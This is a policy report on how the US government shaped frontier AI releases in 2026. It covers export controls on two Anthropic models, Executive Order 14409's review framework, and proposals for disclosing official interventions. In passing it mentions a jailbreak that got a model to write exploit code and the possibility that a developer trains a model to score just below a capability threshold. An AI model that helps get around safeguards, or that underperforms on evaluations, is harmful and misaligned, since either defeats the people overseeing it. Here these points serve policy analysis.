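# Disclosing government influence over which AI models are released, to whom, and on what infrastructure

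## How governments influence AI releases, and what is kept secret

AI companies decide when to release a new model, who may use it and what hardware it runs on, but governments increasingly try to change those decisions. In the United States, home of the most advanced models, officials did so repeatedly during 2026 through export controls, testing agreements, private requests and offers of help with foreign sales. They published little about what they decided or why. A disclosure system requires officials, companies or both to report this kind of influence.

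The release decision is whether and when a model comes out. The access decision is who can use it. A developer can open a model to everyone or limit it to an access tier, which is a class of users such as vetted security teams or paying customers. The infrastructure decision is which chips, data centres and cloud services train and run the model, and in which countries. In practice these decisions overlap, since a rule that keeps advanced chips out of a country also limits who can run a model there.

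An intervention is any government order, request, condition or incentive meant to change which AI models are released, to whom, or on what infrastructure. Governments present orders, but not requests, as legally binding. A company that refuses a request may still face consequences later.

### The levers, from orders to phone calls

Export controls are the most forceful measure US officials have used so far. They require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department can extend them to a single firm by sending it an is-informed letter, a non-public notice that it now needs a licence. In June 2026 the department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the company then took both off the market.

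Later the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of users at the government's request. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Incentives get less attention and mostly affect infrastructure and foreign sales. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a federal programme, created in July 2025, that bundles American hardware, tools and models into ready-made systems for allied countries. Selected companies get faster export licence reviews, priority access to federal credit and help from US officials abroad. A company that hopes for these benefits has a reason to cooperate when officials make other requests. Federal purchasing works similarly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government,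 was considering privacy and security rules for AI contractors.

Officials can also influence AI releases through private conversations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but according to Axios he was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen talks with the company. None of this is necessarily improper. But jawboning, or informal pressure on a private company to do what the government has not ordered by law, can happen through the same kinds of contact, and a phone call leaves no document to publish. A reporting duty that applied only to the Commerce Department would not cover Treasury or the White House.

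### Frontier models, pre-release testing and CAISI

Most of these interventions concern frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, uses a common definition of these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones now available. Because the definition is relative, the set of frontier models changes with each generation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead among US developers. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities set off the policy changes that followed.

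In pre-release testing, a developer lets outside evaluators use a model before launch so they can measure its capabilities, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The US government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST first made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to a footnote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). The agreements gave officials no power to block a launch. But the reviews could still affect how and when new models reach the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

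The early agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's explainer *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI did publish some reports on how safely particular systems performed, but then stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked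 staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier report that three senior officials were moving there outright. Some observers thought the move might bring the centre more money and standing, while critics feared that political staff would alter or mute its findings. The practical problem for anyone designing a disclosure system is that the centre was the obvious body to publish test results and had stopped publishing them.

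When the government classifies information, it marks the information as secret on national security grounds and allows only people with a security clearance and a need to know to see it. Much government information is unpublished but not classified, because nobody has chosen or been required to release it. Public discussion of the main US policy on frontier models has often confused unpublished information with classified information.

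### Executive Order 14409

That policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In May he backed out of signing an earlier version, under which developers would have given the government access to models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a window of 30 days. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, on model releases, gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

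Under section 3(a), the agencies must build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order contains no number, list of tests or definition beyond this procedure, so an outsider cannot work out whether a given model qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

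Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, organisations that get the model early, with the stated aims of secure innovation and better cyber defence for critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

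Under the order, the 30 days run up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as a review before public release. A covered model can therefore go from the government to a chosen group and only later to the public, and the order sets no limit on how long that group can have the model before the public does. A public record that covered only the government's review would omit the period in which some companies have a powerful model and their competitors do not.

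Under section 3(c), none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawyers writing for Just Security point out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement in this order anyway, because it would have needed a statute and the order invokes none. Critics answer that the legal text matters less than what companies have seen happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto system of involuntary pre-approval. The Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only, citing the action against Anthropic ten days after the signing and the GPT-5.6 request two weeks after that. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, also speaks of de facto licensing, so the complaint extends beyond the president's opponents.

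The two readings are compatible, because a framework can be optional in law while a developer concludes that opting out is unwise. How strong that pressure is in a particular case depends on what officials told the company, which is not in the public record. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary framework could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

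### Classified, or only unpublished?

Section 3 of the order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* and the Federation of American Scientists treat the threshold as classified too. That is a natural reading because the classified process produces the threshold, but the wording does not strictly require it. The order does not classify the voluntary framework or the choice of trusted partners, and it does not require anyone to publish them.

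| Item | Status under the order | What the public had by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified | Its existence and the agencies responsible |
| Threshold for a covered model | Commonly read as classified | No official figure or description |
| Designation of a particular model | Unstated; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | No official list |
| Voluntary framework | Not classified; no duty to publish | Press leaks |
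| Trusted partners | Not classified; no duty to publish | No official list or selection criteria |

Before publishing a classified benchmark, officials would have to declassify it or remove the secret parts, and they may have good reasons to refuse. An adversary could learn from the tests which attacks the government can detect, and a developer could train a model to score below the threshold. The framework is unclassified, so someone in the White House could simply decide to publish it. An official there more or less conceded this, telling Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

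Companies also have secrets to protect. Section 3(b) makes government access to a model subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service adds that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could become a target for attackers. These are reasons to withhold technical material about a model, but they do not obviously apply to the rules of the review.

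### The framework nobody published

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to complete the framework. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline", after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that staff went over it the next day with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Forlini described the document as the "current draft" and could not establish whether it was final. Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Officials did not explain whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else.

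Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, chiefly through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. By their account, the framework covers frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run, and under one clause, nothing in it restricts them once released. During the 30-day review, covered models would be kept in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to launch instead of early versions.

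A source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) confirms that the key terms lack definitions. However, Nolan relies on Axios for the limits on staff access, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The wording of those limits is also ambiguous. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, and on that reading the framework would restrict how a company uses its unreleased model internally. That would be a much larger intervention than a test before launch, but the leaks do not show whether this reading is correct.

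The order itself does not exclude open models. Section 3 covers AI models in general and sorts them by cyber capability. If the leaks are right, officials narrowed the policy in a document that only invited companies have seen. The narrower policy leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, the open-weight models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its effect on American open-model companies is disputed. They face fewer obligations, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to carry government approval, and some do not know whether they could submit a model.

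On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from left and right asked for the text of the White House AI framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they requested the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

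The administration added another voluntary arrangement in late September, when six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). As of early November, officials had not said how they would monitor it.

### What a disclosure system has to settle

Publishing the framework would reveal the rules of the review, but not how officials applied them in any particular case. Showing that requires an intervention notice, a public record of who acted, when, on what authority, with what effect and for what stated reason. The hardest part of the design is deciding what these notices must cover. A letter imposing export controls clearly belongs in one. It is less clear whether a notice should cover a cabinet secretary's phone call, or a company's decision to delay a launch because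 it expects such a call.

Who receives the disclosure also matters. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that the public cannot judge the benchmarks or see which firms helped to shape the framework. Some of that information could go to everyone, and some only to members of Congress or reviewers with clearances. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration makes its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. A published list of partners would expose this, but a confidential report to officials of the same administration would not.

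Because a review lasts at most 30 days, an annual report would often come out after the launch it describes, too late for an excluded company to object. But a same-day notice might alert attackers to a dangerous capability while defenders are still patching their systems.

Someone must also report what the government asked for. Several agencies share the review, so each may have only part of the record. The developer knows what officials told it, but it may have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

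Officials who publish nothing face no consequence under Executive Order 14409, because the order does not require them to publish anything and, under section 5, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company passed over as a trusted partner cannot use the order to find out why.

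## Deciding which government contacts must be disclosed

Before anyone can publish an intervention notice, officials need a rule for which of their contacts with AI companies to report. Officials and developers talk about test results, security threats, contracts and launch dates. Most of these conversations don't change a company's plans, and the few that change who gets a model, or when, can sound much like the rest.

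### Formal orders or every contact

A disclosure rule limited to formal orders would be the easiest to enforce, because each order leaves a dated document, but it would miss much of the influence that officials exerted in 2026. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes as the first request of its kind. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei named neither the models nor the sources, so outsiders cannot check the report. If it is right, a rule limited to formal orders would leave out most of this activity.

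Grossman and Shapiro (2023) point out in *Shining a Light on Censorship*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that officials who wanted social media posts removed rarely made outright demands. They asked or suggested, and the platforms usually went along to stay on good terms with their regulators. AI developers that want federal contracts or export licences have much the same reason to comply.

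A rule covering every contact would also fail, because routine messages would obscure the important ones. Leading AI labs regularly work with outside testers, as the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter about CAISI. A single government evaluation could produce dozens of messages about login details, test settings and software bugs. Someone reading the full log would struggle to find the one message in which the government asked for a delay.

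Such a rule would also discourage people from sharing information early. A tester who suspects a flaw might wait to mention it until they are certain, and a company might not warn the government about a dangerous capability if the warning would appear on a public website.

### Persuasion, coercion and the courts

Under the First Amendment, US courts already allow officials to try to persuade a private company to suppress someone's speech, but not to coerce it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for minors. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court looked at how the arrangement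 worked in practice and called it a scheme of state censorship.

Later courts have found the line hard to apply. Grossman and Shapiro contrast two appeals court rulings. In one, a county sheriff broke the law by telling Visa and MasterCard to stop processing payments for a classified advertising site and hinting at prosecution. In the other, a California elections office did not break the law when it flagged a user's posts to Twitter, because it made no threat and Twitter applied its own rules. An AI developer that delays a launch after a call from an official, but does so under its own safety policy, would look more like Twitter.

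In *NRA v. Vullo*, New York's financial regulator Maria Vullo sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the National Rifle Association. An appeals court ruled for Vullo in 2022, partly because the letters were even-handed in tone. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. It gave weight to the association's allegation that Vullo had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Courts weigh the official's tone and regulatory power, how the recipient understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences, but people outside the conversation rarely know most of these things.

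The Supreme Court's other 2024 ruling, *Murthy v. Missouri*, concerned federal officials who had pressed social media platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone, because it found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a personal injury that they could trace to the officials and that a court could remedy. As the Cato Institute explains, the platforms might have removed the posts anyway. A security firm that a developer leaves off an access list would have the same difficulty tracing its harm to officials. The developer could trace the harm easily, but it has reasons not to antagonise the officials.

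When officials privately pressure a company, many of the people harmed never learn of it. Reason's *Two Senators Offer a Bipartisan Solution to Censorship by Proxy* (2026) repeats an example from FIRE, a free speech group. In it, a tax official privately tells Facebook to delete a critic's account or expect audits of its executives, and the critic sees only that the account is gone.

Disclosure can work in these cases because nobody has to prove coercion, trace an injury or show that the company gave in. An official reports the request, and readers can judge it. The report may also provide the evidence needed for a later lawsuit. Grossman and Shapiro conclude that "over-inclusiveness in disclosure is no vice", since the rule forbids nothing. That is fair to the officials, but it doesn't account for the burden on readers and engineers, which is greater for AI because so much of the contact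 is technical.

### The Cato proposal and its draft bill

Grossman and Shapiro would require federal employees to report any request that a company limit or deny services because of someone's protected speech or associations. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would redact and publish the reports. Will Duffield, also of Cato, turned the proposal into a draft bill, which appears in *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (Knight Institute, 2023). The draft would need several changes to work for AI releases.

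| Clause | Duffield's draft | For AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Federal employees using "official authority or influence", but not the president, vice president or uniformed military | Add uniformed officers, and aides who pass on the president's requests |
| What triggers a report | A request to limit or end services to someone because of protected speech or association | A request about a model's release, access or infrastructure, for any reason |
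| What counts as a request | Any order, demand, proposal, suggestion or encouragement | Add offers of benefits and warnings of penalties |
| Requests made through others | An employee who asks someone else to make the request must report it | No change |
| Whose services | US citizens, permanent residents and organisations in the United States | Anyone, including foreign customers |
| Contents | The official's name, agency and position; date; person affected; action sought; speech at issue; exemptions claimed | Name the model instead of the speech; add legal authority, stated reason and any consequence mentioned |
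| Filing deadline | End of the next business day | No change |
| Publication | End of the business day after OMB receives the report | The same, unless security justifies a delay with a fixed end date |
| Exemptions | Those in the Freedom of Information Act; OMB publishes the rest and normally names the exemption | The same, with secret technical details removed and the request itself left in where possible |
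| Notice to those affected | The company tells the user, who can demand the report and sue if OMB withholds any of it | The developer tells customers who lose access; everyone else relies on the public notice |

The most important change is to which requests trigger disclosure. Officials who want to hold back a model usually cite hacking or national security, so a rule about requests "based on" speech would not cover theirs. The JAWBONE Act, a June 2026 Senate bill that covers AI providers, has a similar limit because it focuses on companies' expression. The Cato Institute has since argued that the June export controls on Anthropic's models show how other government powers can restrict speech and access to information far more than pressure over particular content can. The draft also covers only requests to restrict a service, but officials sometimes want a developer to remove restrictions.

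Duffield's definition of "employee" excludes uniformed military because it comes from the Hatch Act, a law on federal employees' political activities. The exclusion matters little for social media, but it would leave a large gap for AI because the director of the NSA, who decides which models are covered frontier models, is by tradition a serving general or admiral.

Next-day publication works for a report about a deleted post, but it may be too soon for a notice about a dangerous model. Even if publication has to wait, officials should still file the report by the next day, so that they state their reasons before they know whether the decision will be popular or lawful. OMB is also an awkward choice of publisher when the request comes from the White House, because the president's staff would control the record.

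### Candour, paperwork and telephone calls

Officials and engineers may speak less freely if they have to report what they say. Some of that caution is desirable, since an official who would be embarrassed to see a request made public has a reason to reconsider it. But it would be a serious problem if a tester kept quiet about a dangerous flaw. A duty to disclose only requests wouldn't cover most technical discussion, and the draft bill requires a description of the request, not a transcript. The public version could also identify a junior tester by agency and job title instead of by name. Even so, some testers would probably avoid recommending a delay they thought wise.

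Critics may also object to the paperwork. Grossman and Shapiro estimate that filing a report would take a couple of minutes, and note that some federal employees already use simple online forms to report contacts with journalists and unofficial foreign travel. Their estimate is too low for AI, because several agencies might have to agree on what to remove from a report before publishing it. But there are far fewer frontier developers than social media users, so officials would have far fewer requests to report.

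Evasion is harder to address, because an official can telephone instead of writing. The draft also covers spoken requests, and an employee who fails to report could lose their job or pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Grossman and Shapiro suggest allowing enforcement actions for up to six years, so that officials cannot rely on a friendly administration to protect them. They also suggest having employees regularly certify that they have reported everything, so that anyone who lied could be prosecuted for making a false statement.

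These measures discourage officials from hiding a call, but they do not help anyone discover a hidden one. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in an article carried by ArcaMax, said that jawboning usually stays hidden unless somebody slips up or a lawsuit forces out the documents. Under Duffield's draft, OMB tells the company when it publishes a report, so the company could notice an inaccurate one, but the company has no duty to disclose a request that an official never reported. For AI releases, requiring developers to report such requests too would make an official's missing report much easier to find.

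### A test for reportable interventions

The general definition of an intervention depends on what officials intend, which a reporting officer cannot easily check. The reporting duty should therefore depend on what officials communicate. A workable definition would treat a contact as a reportable intervention when someone using official authority or influence asks for or orders a particular decision about a model's release, access or infrastructure, or attaches a benefit or penalty to that decision.

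An official's request must be disclosed regardless of how politely it was made, how the company answered, or who started the conversation. If a developer asks whether the government would like it to wait and the official says yes, the official has made a request. Hints are less clear-cut. The fairest standard is whether a reasonable developer would understand that the official wanted a particular decision. Officials who are unsure should file a report.

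An official does not have to report a contact that only provides information, such as describing a threat, sharing a test result or answering a question about the law. General policy that the government has already published needs no separate notice. A formal order to a named company must be disclosed even if the president announces it on social media, because the announcement may leave out the legal authority or the reasons.

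"Access" should include what people may use a model for and its use by the developer's own staff. That definition could cover ordinary purchasing, because any government customer negotiates over what it can do with a product. The rule should therefore exempt the terms of the government's own contracts, unless an official threatens a penalty beyond losing the contract or asks the company to change what it offers other customers.

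### Four cases

Suppose a CAISI tester bypasses a model's safeguards and sends the developer the prompts that worked. This exchange need not be disclosed, because the tester has only provided information, even if the developer then decides on its own to postpone the launch. Disclosure is required if the tester adds that the company should hold the model back until it fixes the flaw, or if a more senior official uses the result to justify a restriction. In June the administration cited the possibility of bypassing safeguards when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A notice of that decision should give the flaw as the stated reason, even though the original technical exchange stays out of the register.

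If an official calls a developer and asks whether it could delay a release by two weeks while banks update their systems, the request is reportable, even if the official claims no legal power and has an excellent reason, and even if the developer refuses. A developer that joins the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 has agreed to a known procedure, so an evaluator's requests within that procedure don't each need a new report. A request for more time than the order allows should be reported.

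The NSA's dealings with AI companies over cryptography are harder to classify. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private discussions had been going on since the summer. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also describes a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies did so. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

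In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. The companies did not mention a request to pause, though they cited a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. A reader cannot tell whether they restricted access on their own initiative or because the NSA asked them to.

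Under the proposed test, neither the companies' warnings to the government nor advice about the wording of an announcement is reportable. A request to confine the work to a small team is reportable if it limits which employees can use an unreleased model and for what purposes. A request to pause is reportable to the extent that it stops staff from testing a model's abilities. A request that mathematicians stop work they do without AI would not be reportable.

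The notice could give the date, the agency, the action it sought and a general security reason without naming an algorithm or describing a method. Publishing it immediately might have revealed to foreign intelligence services that the companies had found something valuable. That reason for delay became much weaker on 2 December, when three federal bodies announced that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). If the NSA had only advised caution, a dated description of that advice would have helped the agency answer the press reports.

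The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and its demand for different terms in its own contract would not have required disclosure.

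That changed at a private meeting on 24 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop Pentagon partners and other agencies from working with Anthropic. Hegseth also raised the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats went well beyond the loss of a contract, so the ultimatum was a reportable intervention.

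After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. These orders would need their own notices, even though officials had announced them publicly. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. A duty to file by the next business day would have required them to state their authority and reasons much sooner.

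On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the procurement statute the Pentagon had invoked. She relied partly on what officials had said and done at the time. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential only days before treating it as a threat, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin rejected a separation of powers claim and some claims against individual agencies. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

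The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which the company challenged in a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude could be unreliable for military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. The dissenting judge did not think a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was the kind of risk the law covers. The decision left Lin's ruling in force.

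On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Nearly nine months after the ultimatum, judges still disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. If the reporting duty had applied only to unlawful pressure, officials could have argued throughout those months that they had nothing to report.

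## What to publish when a model is delayed, restricted or withdrawn

Once a contact counts as a reportable intervention, officials must decide what the notice should include. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the request about GPT-5.6 help answer this, because reporters, lawyers and the companies later pieced together much of what officials had left out.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

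On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

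Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited an unexplained "national security threat". White House adviser David Sacks later wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut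 down*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

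*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. If so, a notice that recorded only the licence requirement would have described a control on foreigners and left out the aim of taking the models away from Americans too.

Anthropic announced the order the same day, but the government did not publish the letter, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. On 15 June Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, correctly expected it to be an is-informed letter under the export control rules, but he could not tell whether it covered the model's weights, its more dangerous outputs or any use of the model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the right statute but discussed its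 use against weapons of mass destruction rather than the ground Lutnick had chosen. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day.

### The legal grounds and the missing explanation

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used that power before. The second, under section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

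In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to control access by every foreign person.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that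 many members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

The department might argue that access gives away the technology, because a foreign lab could send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they are necessary for building cyberattack tools. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument. A customer has since challenged the order in court.

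In his letter, Lutnick named a type of risk but did not explain what was wrong with the models, give evidence of the risk or specify the military use he feared. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Several unofficial explanations appeared over the following weekend. Sacks blamed the jailbreak and Amodei's refusal to act on it. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". Each explanation called for a different remedy. Anthropic could train new safeguards against a jailbreak or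 look for suspicious accounts, but it is unclear how it could prove that it had become serious enough.

Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit code as Fable. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. An administration official replied that other models did not reach Mythos's level of capability. Anthropic's tests show what this jailbreak unlocked, but officials may have worried about what a better one would unlock in a more capable model. Even a short written finding would have shown whether the order was a response to this jailbreak or to the risk of a better one.

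According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement. Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

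### How the order ended

Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks who were quoted in another Fortune (2026) story. The officials published no standard for deciding when it had done so. CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first fixes inadequate, a US official told Axios, and Anthropic had to make more.

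On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable stayed restricted. Semafor first reported the change that evening. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

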